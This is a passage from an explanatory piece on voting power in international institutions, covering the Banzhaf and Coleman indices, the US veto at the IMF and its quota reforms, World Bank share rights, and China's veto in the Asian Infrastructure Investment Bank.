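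The Council's power to act is 848/32,768, or 2.6 percent. It was 2.8 percent when the Council had its original eleven seats and required seven votes. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the Council's rules had nearly immobilised it from the start and that enlargement reduced its power to act further.

This model leaves out abstention. Felsenthal and Machover point out that a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, so the actual rule is nine yes votes and no permanent member against. Nine elected members could pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained, although their combined weight of 9 would fail in the model. The model describes the power to block correctly but makes passing a resolution look harder than it is.

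### Why the IMF index gives the United States and Japan equal power

Petróczy calculated Banzhaf shares for all 191 members of the IMF's Board of Governors at each threshold from 50 to 87 percent. The Board normally decides by simple majority but requires 85 percent for some major questions.

| | United States | Japan | China | Germany | India | Brazil | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
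| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.63% | 2.22% | 0.29% |
| Banzhaf share, 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.43% | 2.05% | 0.27% |
| Banzhaf share, 85% threshold | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% | 2.58% | 0.48% |

At a 50 percent threshold, the United States has a larger share of power than of votes, and the other large members have a slightly smaller one. Power and vote shares match most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 percent, depending on how the difference is measured. At 58 percent, the American Banzhaf share is 16.93 percent, and no member's power share differs from its vote share by more than about 3 percent in relative terms. But the higher threshold reduces the Board's power to act from about 50 percent to 26 percent.

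When a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, only the United States can veto it alone, yet a power index that assumes members vote at random rates the United States as barely more powerful than Germany. Under random voting, coalitions extremely rarely reach 85 percent, and most that do have few votes to spare. Almost any of them would fail if it lost a member with 5 or 6 percent of the votes, so the index counts Germany as critical nearly as often as the United States.

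Coleman's measures make the change easier to see. In *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Leech (2002) calculated them using the 1999 weights.

| Threshold | Board's power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 21.9% | 98.3% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| 75% | 0.58% | 100% (rounded) | 0.58% | 92.7% |
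| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% |

The American index is 100 percent at both thresholds, but the United States has a veto only at 85 percent. At 75 percent, the other members together held 82.45 percent of the votes and could have outvoted it. The index still rounds to 100 because the others almost never agree that widely when votes are random. At 85 percent, the United States can block a decision that every other government supports. Japan cannot, however high its index, because it needs allies. The index therefore gives almost no weight to the protection a veto provides when all the other members unite against a state.

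Other members can also block if they combine their votes. On present weights, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands together hold just over 16 percent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa hold 14.15 percent, short of the 15 percent needed to block, but would pass it with Saudi Arabia. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the Fund, warned in 1943 that a high threshold would protect the United States from changes it opposed but also restrict the changes it could make.

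Leech therefore recommends simple majorities for all decisions, arguing in part that the United States would gain influence. That advice suits a state that mainly wants new policies adopted, but a state that fears a change to its own rights or payments may reasonably prefer a certain veto to a better chance of winning votes. Banzhaf shares cannot settle this choice, because they add up to 100 percent at every threshold and so do not show how little the Board as a whole can do when a decision needs 85 percent of the votes. Leech himself warns against using them to compare thresholds.

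Treating the Banzhaf share as a target is dangerous. Leech calculated how many votes the United States would need for its Banzhaf share to equal its actual 1999 vote share of 17.55 percent. It would need 14 percent of the votes under a 50 percent threshold, but almost 70 percent under an 85 percent threshold, which no other member would accept.

The Banzhaf index also has a more technical problem, which is that it may understate the power of a veto. Suppose three states decide by unanimity. Each is critical in one winning coalition, so each has an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/4. A state that could decide everything alone would have an index of 1. One might expect each of the three to have at least a third of that state's power, since together they can do everything it could and each can stop the others. The index is lower because when two of the three vote no, neither could change the result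 by switching alone, so the index doesn't count either state as blocking.

In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) set five tests for how a measure should treat members with a veto. The Banzhaf measure fails four, the Shapley–Shubik index fails two, and their own recursive measure passes all five. The recursive measure gives partial credit to members who help to produce a result without being critical, which raises the figure in the example from 1/4 to 5/12. Because Abizadeh and Vetta wrote the tests and also proposed the measure that passes them, the result is better evidence that the older indices have a weakness than that the recursive measure is the right replacement.

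### What the indices leave out

In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, the political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) object to using power indices at all. They argue that the indices either ignore what governments want or include preferences in ways that give unstable results. Two governments that always disagree will rarely form a winning coalition together, but the standard count treats that coalition as no less likely than one between close allies.

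Leech replies that power indices are meant for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour. A treaty may last for decades, and its drafters cannot know who will be allied with whom or which questions will come up. Penrose likewise thought that future votes were more random than they appeared to the voters, because nobody could easily predict a representative's decisions. This defence is stronger for a new institution with a broad remit than for one that already has two rival blocs. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *Myths and meanings of voting power*, call for a unified study of the power that comes from the rules alone and the power that members actually have.

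A designer can partly meet the objection by merging members who are likely to vote together and repeating the count. If Elm always votes with Arden, the satellite service becomes [65; 50, 20, 15, 15]. The pair's Banzhaf share is 70 percent, and the share of each of the other three members falls from 13 percent to 10 percent, although their votes are unchanged.

Garrett and Tsebelis's follow-up article, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, attacks the claim that random voting is a neutral way to represent uncertainty. The results depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. In the Security Council, if permanent members can only vote yes or no, with equal probability, the chance that none of the five votes no is 1/32, or 3 percent. If abstention is a third equally likely choice, the chance is 13 percent. Not knowing governments' intentions gives the analyst no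 reason to prefer either figure, so a conclusion that changes with this choice deserves little weight.

Influence is also different from success. If members vote at random, a member's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half its absolute Banzhaf index. In the first EEC Council this was 66 percent for France and 50 percent for Luxembourg, whose vote could never change the result. A small state whose interests usually match the majority's will be on the winning side much more often than that, and a powerful state with unusual aims may be there less often. The political theorist Brian Barry used the term "luck" for the part of success that does not come from being decisive.

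Control of the agenda, the right to decide which proposals reach a vote, is the hardest missing factor to include in these calculations. Under a simple majority, Arden's four partners can together pass a decision without it. If the treaty lets only Arden make proposals, the partners lose that ability, but the weights, the threshold and every index stay the same.

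## Setting weights and a threshold: the IMF and the World Bank

The American veto at the IMF depends on a voting weight and a threshold, and governments have bargained over both since 1944. The World Bank has a similar system but protects its shareholders from dilution differently.

### How an IMF vote is built

An IMF member gets its basic votes plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of its quota, the subscription it pays to the Fund. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, valued against a basket of five major currencies. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, puts Ethiopia's quota at SDR 300.7 million and its total at 4,459 votes. Of these, 3,007 come from the quota and 1,452 are basic votes. The United States also has 1,452 basic votes, which are less than 0.2 percent of its total, compared with a third of Ethiopia's.

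The founders gave every member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11 percent of all votes. That share fell to about 2 percent as quotas grew, until a reform agreed in 2008 fixed it at 5.5 percent.

Members also agreed on the present quota formula in 2008. *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques's summary of research at Boston University, sets out the formula's four variables.

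| Variable | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50% | Three-year average, counted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent adjusted for differences in prices |
| Openness | 30% | Yearly payments to and from other countries, apart from financial flows, averaged over five years |
| Variability | 15% | How far current receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend over 13 years |
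| Reserves | 5% | Twelve-month average of official reserves |

The formula uses each country's share of the world total. Suppose a country has 10 percent of world GDP, 6 percent of openness, 8 percent of variability and 20 percent of reserves. Its weighted sum is 5 + 1.8 + 1.2 + 1, or 9 percent. The formula then raises every country's sum to the power 0.95 and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The exponent, called the compression factor, narrows the gaps between members. A country whose sum is 100 times another's gets a calculated quota 79 times as large.

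The formula's result guides negotiations but does not bind anyone. Governments normally use the formula to share out new quotas and leave existing ones alone, so a member's actual quota can stay far from its calculated one for decades. A member's quota determines what it pays in, how much it can normally borrow, its share of any new SDRs the Fund issues, and most of its votes. A government that accepts a smaller quota share to settle an argument about votes may therefore lose some access to loans.

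### Which decisions need 50, 70 and 85 percent

The Fund's treaty, the Articles of Agreement, sets three main thresholds.

| Threshold | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Loans, reviews of members' economic policies, the choice of managing director and most other business |
| 70 percent of all votes | Interest charged to borrowers, interest paid on SDRs, and suspension of the voting rights of a member that persistently breaks its obligations |
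| 85 percent of all votes | Changes in quotas, creation or cancellation of SDRs, gold sales, changes in the number of Executive Board seats, expulsion of a member, and amendments to the treaty |

The 70 and 85 percent thresholds are shares of all votes in the Fund, so a member's absence has the same effect as a vote against. Treaty amendments require a double majority because three fifths of the members must also accept them.

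The United States can block a decision alone only at the highest threshold, 85 percent of the votes. The Fund also cannot change any member's quota, however small the member, without that member's consent, and amending this rule requires unanimity. The other members therefore cannot cut the American quota on their own, and can reduce the American share only by raising their own quotas, which requires the same 85 percent.

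### How the top threshold rose from 80 to 85 percent

The 1944 treaty required 80 percent of the votes for quota changes and amendments. The United States held about a third of the votes in the Fund's first years, partly because the Soviet Union stayed out, so its share could fall considerably before it lost its veto.

European governments wanted the first increase in the IMF's voting threshold. The First Amendment, which took effect in 1969, allowed the Fund to create special drawing rights (SDRs), a new reserve asset. The six members of the European Economic Community feared that the Fund would create too many. Together they held between 15 and 20 percent of the votes, enough to block a decision that required an 85 percent majority but not one that required 80 percent. The amendment set the threshold for creating SDRs at 85 percent and raised the threshold for quota changes in a general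 review to the same level. The United States, with about 22 percent of the votes, could already block decisions at 80 percent, so the change gave it no immediate benefit.

By 1978 the American share had slipped just below 20 percent, as oil exporters and others received larger quotas. The Second Amendment, which took effect that year, raised the threshold for amending the treaty from 80 to 85 percent. This time the change served the United States, whose negotiators had accepted a smaller share on the understanding that it would keep its veto. The dilution margin, which is how much total votes can grow before a member loses its veto, measures how much protection the higher threshold gave.

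| Year | American share of IMF votes | Margin at 80 percent | Margin at 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | About 22% | 10% | 46% |
| 1978 | Just under 20% | No veto | 33% |
| 2026 | 16.49% | No veto | 9.9% |

The World Bank's members made the same change in 1989, raising the threshold for amending the Bank's treaty to 85 percent. This allowed the American share of votes to fall below 20 percent without ending the American veto over amendments.

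At both institutions, then, the United States gave up some of its voting share to other members in exchange for a higher threshold for changing the rules, so it kept the power to block any further change.

### The 2010 reform and the wait for Congress

In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double quotas, give more votes to countries such as China and India, and reduce Western Europe's dominance of the 24-seat Executive Board. The Obama administration supported the agreement but could not persuade Congress to pass the necessary funding changes, as The Express Tribune's *Three-Month Delay* reported.

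The agreement linked two decisions with different thresholds. The quota increases needed the consent of members with 70 percent of quotas, which the others could reach without the United States. But the members had also agreed that no increase would take effect until a treaty amendment making every Board seat elected was in force. That amendment needed 85 percent of the votes, so the link gave Congress control over the whole package. According to IOL's *IMF delays new reforms*, 141 of the 188 members had ratified the reform when the next quota review was due to end. That was more than the 113 required, but without the United States they could not reach 85 percent of the votes.

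The Fund kept extending its deadline for consent. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2015), published on 17 December, proposed another six months. Congress approved the reform the next day as part of a large spending bill. The amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF's page on members' quotas and votes.

The delay held back later reforms. The Fund postponed the fifteenth quota review because it could not sensibly adjust quota shares again before the agreed changes took effect. The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* (2016) reports that the Executive Board expressed regret in November 2016 that the timetable could not be met. The review ended in 2020 without a quota increase. The 2010 agreement, which reflected the world economy of the late 2000s, therefore remains the last to shift quota shares between members.

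The delay also gave rising states a reason to seek alternatives. While the reform was pending, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa set up a development bank and a pool of currency reserves, and China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China had other reasons for founding a bank, so the delay alone cannot explain its decision. But it showed other governments that an American administration could negotiate a reform, support it in public and still fail to deliver it.

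The Fund could still lend in these years because members had also given it large credit lines. That made the delay easier for Congress to tolerate and left the countries waiting for votes with little leverage.

### The sixteenth review: an equal increase, still waiting

On 15 December 2023 the Board of Governors approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota. At the same time, the Fund would cut back its New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of standing credit lines from 40 participants. An equal percentage increase leaves every member's share of the votes unchanged. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, a guide to the request before Congress, points out that the United States would keep its veto and that no other country would gain power relative to the rest.

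This increase takes effect only when members with 85 percent of quotas have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). They included China, Russia and Iran, but not the United States, Italy or Mexico. The increase cannot take effect without American consent, because the United States holds about 17.4 percent of quotas, slightly more than its share of votes, and all the other members together hold only about 82.6 percent.

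The 85 percent condition protects the United States from the effects of its own delay. If the increases took effect for everyone else while Congress was still deciding, the American share of votes would fall to about 11.7 percent and the United States would lose its veto. A lower condition would have put pressure on Congress to act, but the United States had little reason to accept one because it could block the original decision.

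The Executive Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority of votes cast, which keeps the agreement from lapsing, but it cannot bring the agreement into force. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that the Board approved a further extension in May 2026, to 15 November. On 14 October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

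So far the wait has had little effect on lending. Most of the governments that had made direct loans to the Fund extended them. A few had not done so by October 2025, which reduced the Fund's lending capacity by about 2 percent.

### The seventeenth review and the Diriyah principles

The next review is due to end in 2028 and is supposed to bring quotas closer to members' positions in the world economy. According to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, emerging and developing countries, including China, produce about 60 percent of world output and hold about 40 percent of the votes. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group critical of both institutions, reports in its *Spring Meetings 2026 Wrap-up* (2026) that the review cannot conclude until the US Congress approves the money from the sixteenth review.

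Members could not agree on a new distribution, so they started with principles. The IMF (2026) published the Diriyah Guiding Principles in April 2026, and its ministerial steering committee, the International Monetary and Financial Committee, endorsed them that month. The IMFC (2026) described them as a milestone in governance reform. They contain several commitments on votes:

- Changes in quota shares should better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy.
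- They should protect the shares of the poorest members.
- No single review should bring "excessive change" in any member's share, up or down.
- All members should carry out completed reforms in a timely manner.

The principles give no figure for an excessive change and no date for closing the gaps. A state that would lose votes can call almost any proposal excessive, and a state that would gain them can cite the promise to reflect economic weight. The commitment to timely action plainly applies to the delays in Washington, but it sets no consequence for further delay. Members also disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own criteria, and have agreed only to work on a new one.

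Governments restated their positions in the autumn. Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reported that in September finance ministers from the BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, called for a stronger voice at both institutions. Bessent said in October that any realignment should reflect economic position and use a new formula. But he also said that future reviews should depend on whether the Fund needs more resources, and that it has enough now. Members normally shift shares by distributing new quotas unevenly, so they could not shift them this way if the Fund needed no new quotas.

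### What the formula would do to the veto

Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques report that realigning all Fund quotas strictly by the current formula would cut the American share of votes from 16.49 to 13.99 percent, ending the US veto. China's share would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent, just short of a veto of its own. Many of the poorest members would lose quota share. All members accepted the formula in 2008, but the United States now has strong reason to block its result, which also offers little to much of the developing world outside Asia.

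The Fund could bring China to the same level less drastically by raising only China's quota until it held 13.84 percent of the votes. The American share would then fall to about 15.05 percent. The United States would keep its veto, but its dilution margin would shrink from 9.9 percent to about 0.3 percent. For the United States to keep its veto after any later increase for India or others, it would need an increase of its own, a cut in someone else's share or a threshold above 85 percent.

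The Boston University researchers propose a new formula that would give GDP a weight of 85 percent and variability 15 percent, and lower the compression factor from 0.95 to 0.903. A country 100 times as large as another on these measures would then have a calculated quota 64 times as large. The United States would keep more than 15 percent of the votes, China would stay below 15 percent, and the quota share of other emerging and developing countries would rise from 32.04 to 36.2 percent. The researchers chose the formula partly for this result. They define a feasible reform as one that keeps the American and euro-area vetoes and gives no rival a new one. Their proposal therefore shows how far redistribution can go within those limits, but they do not argue in it that the limits are fair.

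Another route is to increase basic votes. A group of 134 developing countries has asked the Fund to restore them to 11 percent of the total, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026). That would cut the American share to about 15.6 percent. The United States could accept basic votes of up to 14.3 percent of the total without losing its veto. At that level, its 17.4 percent of quotas would give it the same percentage of the remaining 85.7 percent of votes, and its own basic votes would bring its share to almost exactly 15 percent. More basic votes would help small states considerably, but they would also reduce China's share, so this reform alone would widen the largest gap.

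### World Bank shares and the right to refuse dilution

Members of the World Bank's main lending arm have one vote for each share they hold, plus basic votes. The Bank can increase its capital with 75 percent of the votes, a threshold at which no member has a veto. But when it issues new shares, its treaty gives each member a pre-emptive right to buy enough of them to keep its existing proportion. Private companies often give their shareholders the same protection.

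Suppose the five states in the invented satellite service hold 100 shares, of which Arden has 40, and a decision needs 65 percent. To give Dace more influence, the members issue 20 new shares. If Dace buys all of them, Arden will hold 40 of 120 shares, or 33 percent, and lose its veto. But Arden has the right to buy 8 of the new shares, which would give it 48 of 120, still 40 percent. If every member uses its right, each member's percentage stays the same and Dace gains no influence.

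A realignment at the Bank therefore depends on members agreeing not to use their rights to buy new shares. Unlike the American veto at the IMF, these rights belong to every shareholder, so a middle-sized European state can also refuse dilution. To keep its proportion, however, a member has to pay for the new shares. At the IMF, members have no equivalent right to a fixed part of an increase, but the United States can protect its share by stopping the increase altogether.

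Lipscy found that Japan gained influence faster at the Bank, where members had better alternatives, than at the Fund, even though pre-emptive rights might be expected to make the Bank slower to change. A right to refuse dilution may do little to slow change when its holders see a reason to give way. They saw none in the Bank's latest shareholding review, in 2025. The Bretton Woods Project, drawing on the news outlet Devex, reports that the review ended without a realignment because there was "not sufficient support for issuing new shares".

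Some shares may still be available without a new issue. The deadline for subscribing to the 2018 capital increase passed in April 2026, and in *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2026), the G-24, a group of developing countries, welcomed talks on the shares left unallocated. The next full review is due in 2030.

### The case for the American veto and the case against it

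Supporters can argue that the veto keeps the largest contributor in the Fund. Congress has to approve American contributions, and it might refuse to pay for an institution whose rules other governments could rewrite against American wishes. The United States withdrew from UNESCO, where it had no such protection, which makes the risk credible. The veto also does not let the United States force through or stop a loan, because the Board decides on lending by simple majority.

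The best evidence for opponents of the US veto is the IMF's 2010 reform, which the US Congress held up for five years even though the US administration supported it. The delay to the sixteenth review is even harder to defend, because that review would not reduce the US voting share. Amendments to the IMF's articles need 85 percent of the voting power, so the United States can also block any proposal to remove its veto.

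Even if the United States had no veto, other members could not make it pay a larger subscription, because a quota cannot change without its holder's consent. This weakens the financial argument for the veto. The veto lets the United States block changes to other members' quotas, the creation of SDRs, gold sales and amendments to the treaty. There is a fair case for protecting a major creditor on gold sales or new obligations, but a weaker one for extending that protection to the relative size of other members' quotas, which are supposed to follow the world economy.

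Abolishing the veto would not end American influence. Stone's evidence on IMF lending suggests that the United States has put informal pressure on decisions it could not veto. Bessent's current demands, such as an end to the World Bank's ban on financing oil and gas production, also concern policies that do not depend on an 85 percent vote. The United States might therefore lose less than it fears if it gave up the veto on quotas alone.

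A new institution could protect a leading contributor while limiting delay. Its treaty could let that contributor reject a redistribution when governments vote on it, but set a deadline for ratifying any redistribution they approve. After the deadline, the change would take effect for the members that had ratified it. The Fund has used part of this idea for its credit lines. Planned cuts go ahead once participants with 90 percent of the total consent, and lapse only for those that have not consented. In October 2025, two participants with a combined 16.1 percent had yet to agree, which was enough to delay the cuts for everyone.

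## A rising power writes the rule: China in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) lends for transport, energy, water and other projects, mainly in Asia. China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed it in October 2013, and 57 countries signed its treaty in 2015. China had few votes in the older institutions relative to the size of its economy. It still has only 6.08 percent at the IMF and, according to Wikipedia's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, 5.47 percent at the Asian Development Bank. Because the AIIB was new, China could help write its voting rule before any other member had privileges to defend.

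### From 30 percent of the capital to 26 percent of the votes

The *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2015) give each member one vote per share and each founding member 600 extra votes. Basic votes make up 12 percent of the total, so the total equals the sum of share votes and founder votes divided by 0.88.

The treaty allotted 981,514 shares to the 57 founders, at $100,000 each.

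| | All 57 founders | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share votes | 981,514 | 297,804 |
| Founder votes | 34,200 | 600 |
| Basic votes | 138,506 | 2,430 |
| Total | 1,154,220 | 300,834 |

China had 30.34 percent of the allotted capital and 26.06 percent of the votes. *Doing the Math on AIIB Governance* (Higashikokubaru, 2015) calculated the same voting share. The Maldives, with 72 shares, had 0.007 percent of the capital and 0.27 percent of the votes.

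A Super Majority decision needs the support of two thirds of the governors, who each represent one member, and those governors must hold at least three quarters of all votes. Any member with more than 25 percent of the votes can therefore block it. Ransdell (2018), in *Institutional Innovation by the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, considers the founder votes far too small to check China. Without them, China would have had 26.91 percent of the votes. They cut its margin above 25 percent from 1.9 percentage points to 1.1, which left its veto in place.

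### What China can block

| Majority | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| Super Majority | Raising the bank's capital or one member's subscription; electing or removing the president; changing the size or composition of the Board of Directors; making the board resident; raising the lending limit; lending to non-members; suspending a member; closing the bank; most treaty amendments |
| Three quarters of all votes, in the Board of Directors | Major operational and financial policies; delegating authority to the president |
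| Special Majority: more than half of the governors, with more than half of all votes | Admitting members; new types of financing; setting up subsidiaries |
| More than half of the votes cast | Individual loans, the budget, strategy and most other business |

China can by itself block any decision in the first two rows, but none in the last two. Each member can also veto projects in its own territory. The Center for Global Development's *I Just Read the AIIB's Articles of Agreement* (2015) judged that China's veto covered more decisions than the vetoes of leading shareholders in other development banks, although it did not cover individual projects.

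Other members can also block a decision that needs a Super Majority, but unlike China they must combine to do so. With 106 members holding shares in June 2026, any 36 can stop such a decision by withholding their votes, however small their subscriptions. The 54 members from outside Asia and Oceania together hold about 27 percent of the votes, so they could also block one by voting weight.

China's veto over the AIIB presidency formalises a kind of influence that other banks left to custom. The Asian Development Bank has always had a Japanese president under an informal understanding between Japan and the United States. China can block the election of any candidate it opposes and the removal of any president it supports, but it needs two thirds of the governors to elect its own candidate.

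The bank's first president, Jin Liqun, served two five-year terms, the maximum. In June 2025 the governors elected Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese vice-minister of finance, and her term began on 16 January 2026. The campaign group Urgewald argues in *AIIB moves closer to Beijing's center of power* (2026) that the appointment brings the bank nearer to the Chinese leadership, because Zou sits on the Communist Party's Central Committee. But Jin had also been a Chinese vice-minister of finance. The handover changed no votes, and the president votes only to break ties on the board. The post is more important than that vote suggests, however, because the president now has delegated power to approve projects, according to a fact sheet from AIIB (2026).

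### Why new members have not diluted the veto

In 2015, other members could have added some 49,000 votes, about 4.3 percent of the bank's total, before China lost its veto, assuming China's own votes stayed the same. China's share of the votes has hardly changed since, although that margin looked small for a bank that was seeking new members.

| Date | Members | China's share of subscribed capital | China's share of votes |
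|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015, as allotted | 57 | 30.34% | 26.06% |
| May 2018 | 64 | – | 26.64% |
| Spring 2019 | 70 | 30.89% | 26.6% |
| June 2026 | 106 | 30.50% | About 26.1% |

The 2018 vote figure comes from Ransdell. The 2019 figure comes from the vote table in a filing by AIIB (2019), and the latest comes from applying the formula to the shareholdings in AIIB's *Condensed Financial Statements* (2026). The true current figure is probably nearer 26.4 percent, because the treaty suspends votes on shares whose payment is overdue, and members were $204 million behind.

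Most newcomers bought very few shares. Many African and Latin American members hold 50 shares each, worth $5 million. The treaty allotted 31,810 shares to Brazil and 5,905 to South Africa, but each also took only 50. Each new member reduces the others' portion of the basic votes, but China has so few of these that the loss barely affects it.

The treaty also limits how many shares a large new member could buy. Members from Asia and Oceania, a region that for this purpose includes Russia and the Middle East, must keep at least 75 percent of the subscribed capital unless a Super Majority agrees otherwise. They held 76.3 percent in June 2026. A new member from outside the region, such as the United States, could therefore buy at most about 16,500 shares, roughly half of Britain's holding, without China's consent.

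New members could not end China's narrow veto while the bank's authorised capital stays at $100 billion. The bank has only 23,678 shares left to sell, and if other countries bought them all, China would still hold about 25.5 percent of the votes. Even an unlimited number of new members could not push it below about 25.4 percent. This applies to Japan too, which would count as a regional member, although Ransdell suggests that its later entry could conceivably upset the veto.

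Raising that limit takes a Super Majority, so China can block it. If China agrees, it has a pre-emptive right to buy new shares, as every member does at the AIIB and the World Bank. Removing this right from the treaty would require unanimity. The other members therefore cannot take away China's veto, though China can give it up by letting them buy more shares.

### What China said about the veto

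Chinese officials said in 2015 that China was not seeking a veto. The finance ministry explained that the votes of China and the other founders would gradually shrink as more countries joined, as reported in Tempo's *China to Hold Slightly over 30 Pct of New Development Bank*. According to Ransdell, negotiators told researchers that China had been willing to go without a blocking share if Japan and the United States had joined as founders.

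This account has some merit. The negotiators set regional members' shares by the size of their economies, and Japan's absence left China with a larger part of the regional total. Basic votes also made up 12 percent of all votes, more than twice the IMF's 5.5 percent.

China could easily have avoided the veto. If it had left about 12,300 of its shares, 4 percent of its holding, to other members, its share of the votes would have fallen to the 25 percent threshold. If the drafters had copied the Asian Development Bank's rule that basic votes make up 20 percent of the total, China would have had 23.9 percent of the votes and no veto. They copied much else from that bank's charter, including its definition of a Super Majority. China may not have demanded a veto, but it accepted a formula that produced one and a treaty that protects it, and the promised dilution of its voting share has not happened.

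### Signs of how China has used its position

The AIIB itself acknowledges the veto. In a prospectus for American investors, it says that any member with over 25 percent of the votes could effectively block decisions that need a Super Majority. In its accounts, it lists China as a shareholder with "significant influence" over its financial and operating policies.

A threat to use the veto would leave little public trace. Lichtenstein (2018), the bank's first general counsel, notes in *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* that its directors make many decisions by asking whether anyone objects. Management can drop a proposal before that stage if it expects China to refuse. The published record is more useful for showing what passed. For example, AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) record that directors approved a revised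 risk policy by the required three quarters of all votes, a decision that China could have blocked.

The clearest case of Chinese obstruction concerned Taiwan, which is a full member of the Asian Development Bank. The treaty says that a member responsible for a non-sovereign applicant's foreign relations must present or agree to its application. Ransdell reports that Taiwan abandoned its bid when Beijing required it to join under a name Beijing had approved. This clause, rather than the 25 percent line, gave China control over an admission it could not have blocked alone under the voting rule.

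The lending figures give less support to the fear that China would use the bank mainly for itself. Loans to the Chinese government and Chinese state-owned borrowers totaled $1.9 billion in June 2026, about 6 percent of all outstanding loans. In the first half of the year, 38 percent of the bank's income from loans and guarantees came from South Asia and 5 percent from East Asia. The treaty also bars the bank from restricting contracts to firms from particular countries. China could still influence which policies or projects are proposed, and it could gain more from a good reputation than from cheap loans it does not need.

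### Why Britain and Germany joined and the United States and Japan did not

Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join the bank, despite American criticism, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. By then their refusal could not have stopped the bank, because twenty-two Asian countries had signed a memorandum to create it in October 2014 and the treaty needed ratification by only ten states with half of the capital between them. China's ability to proceed without the Europeans resembles the "go-it-alone power" that Gruber described, although European governments had less to fear from being left out than Mexico did from being left out of a neighbouring trade bloc.

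The British government presented membership as a way to build economic ties with Asia. The treaty also rewarded early entry by giving founders the 600 votes and a lasting right to name a director or alternate director in their group of countries, permanently or in turn. Members from outside the region got three of the 12 board seats. Germany, their largest shareholder, now has about 4.1 percent of the votes, and Britain has about 2.8 percent. Britain's paid-in capital is $611 million, a modest sum for a say in the bank's lending standards. Access to contracts was a weaker reason to join, since firms from non-member countries can also compete for them.

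The American and Japanese governments publicly questioned the bank's standards of governance and lending. They had another reason for caution because they led the Asian Development Bank, the new bank's closest counterpart. Lichtenstein notes that the United States had at first also been unenthusiastic about the Inter-American and Asian development banks, partly because it feared competition with the World Bank. It joined both when its foreign policy changed, but as a leading shareholder.

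The AIIB could not offer the United States that role. Even if the United States had taken every share reserved for countries outside the region, it would have had 250,000, fewer than China. Congress, which was then holding up the IMF reform, would also have had to approve the money. If the negotiators' account is right, Japan could have obtained a regional stake large enough to end China's veto. Staying out therefore worked against any country whose main worry was Chinese control. Canada, a close American ally, was among the first 13 new applicants that the bank approved, in March 2017.

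### Equal founders and joint leaders

China accepted a very different rule in the Shanghai-based New Development Bank, which it founded with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. The five founders hold equal shares, although China's economy is much larger than any other founder's. The bank's most important decisions need the support of four founders and two thirds of all votes, so no founder has a veto, but any two can block a decision.

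The NDB's founders have equal votes, but China's financial weight still matters to the bank's business. The bank's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that Chinese currency made up 36 percent of the value of the year's project approvals, compared with 8 percent for Indian rupees and 2 percent for South African rand.

The Asian Development Bank (ADB) lies between these arrangements. Japan and the United States each hold 15.6 percent of its shares and about 12.7 percent of its votes. Neither can block a Super Majority alone, but together they can, with just over 25 percent of the votes. They must agree to use this joint veto, whereas China can use its veto in the AIIB alone. China holds 6.4 percent of the ADB's shares, according to the ADB, so it could hope for much more influence in a new institution.

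China's choices suggest that it had no fixed view of how international banks should allocate votes. It accepted equal votes in the New Development Bank, which it founded with four other large states that would have resisted a junior role, but accepted weighted votes and a veto for itself in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which had dozens of smaller contributors.

### Did China copy the American position in the World Bank?

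In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China copied the basic method the United States had used at the World Bank. Votes mostly follow capital, and a threshold lets the largest shareholder block major changes. China began with less weight than the United States had. Lichtenstein puts the American share of World Bank votes at 35 percent in 1947, when amendments needed 80 percent. If American votes had stayed the same, total votes could have grown by 75 percent before the United States lost its veto. China's equivalent margin in 2015 was 4.3 percent.

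But China's veto covers more than the American veto in the World Bank, which applies to treaty amendments. China's also applies to capital increases, the presidency and major policies. The margin by which China's voting share exceeds the veto threshold is also a poor guide to how long the veto will last, because only new shares could eliminate that margin, and they cannot be created without China's vote.

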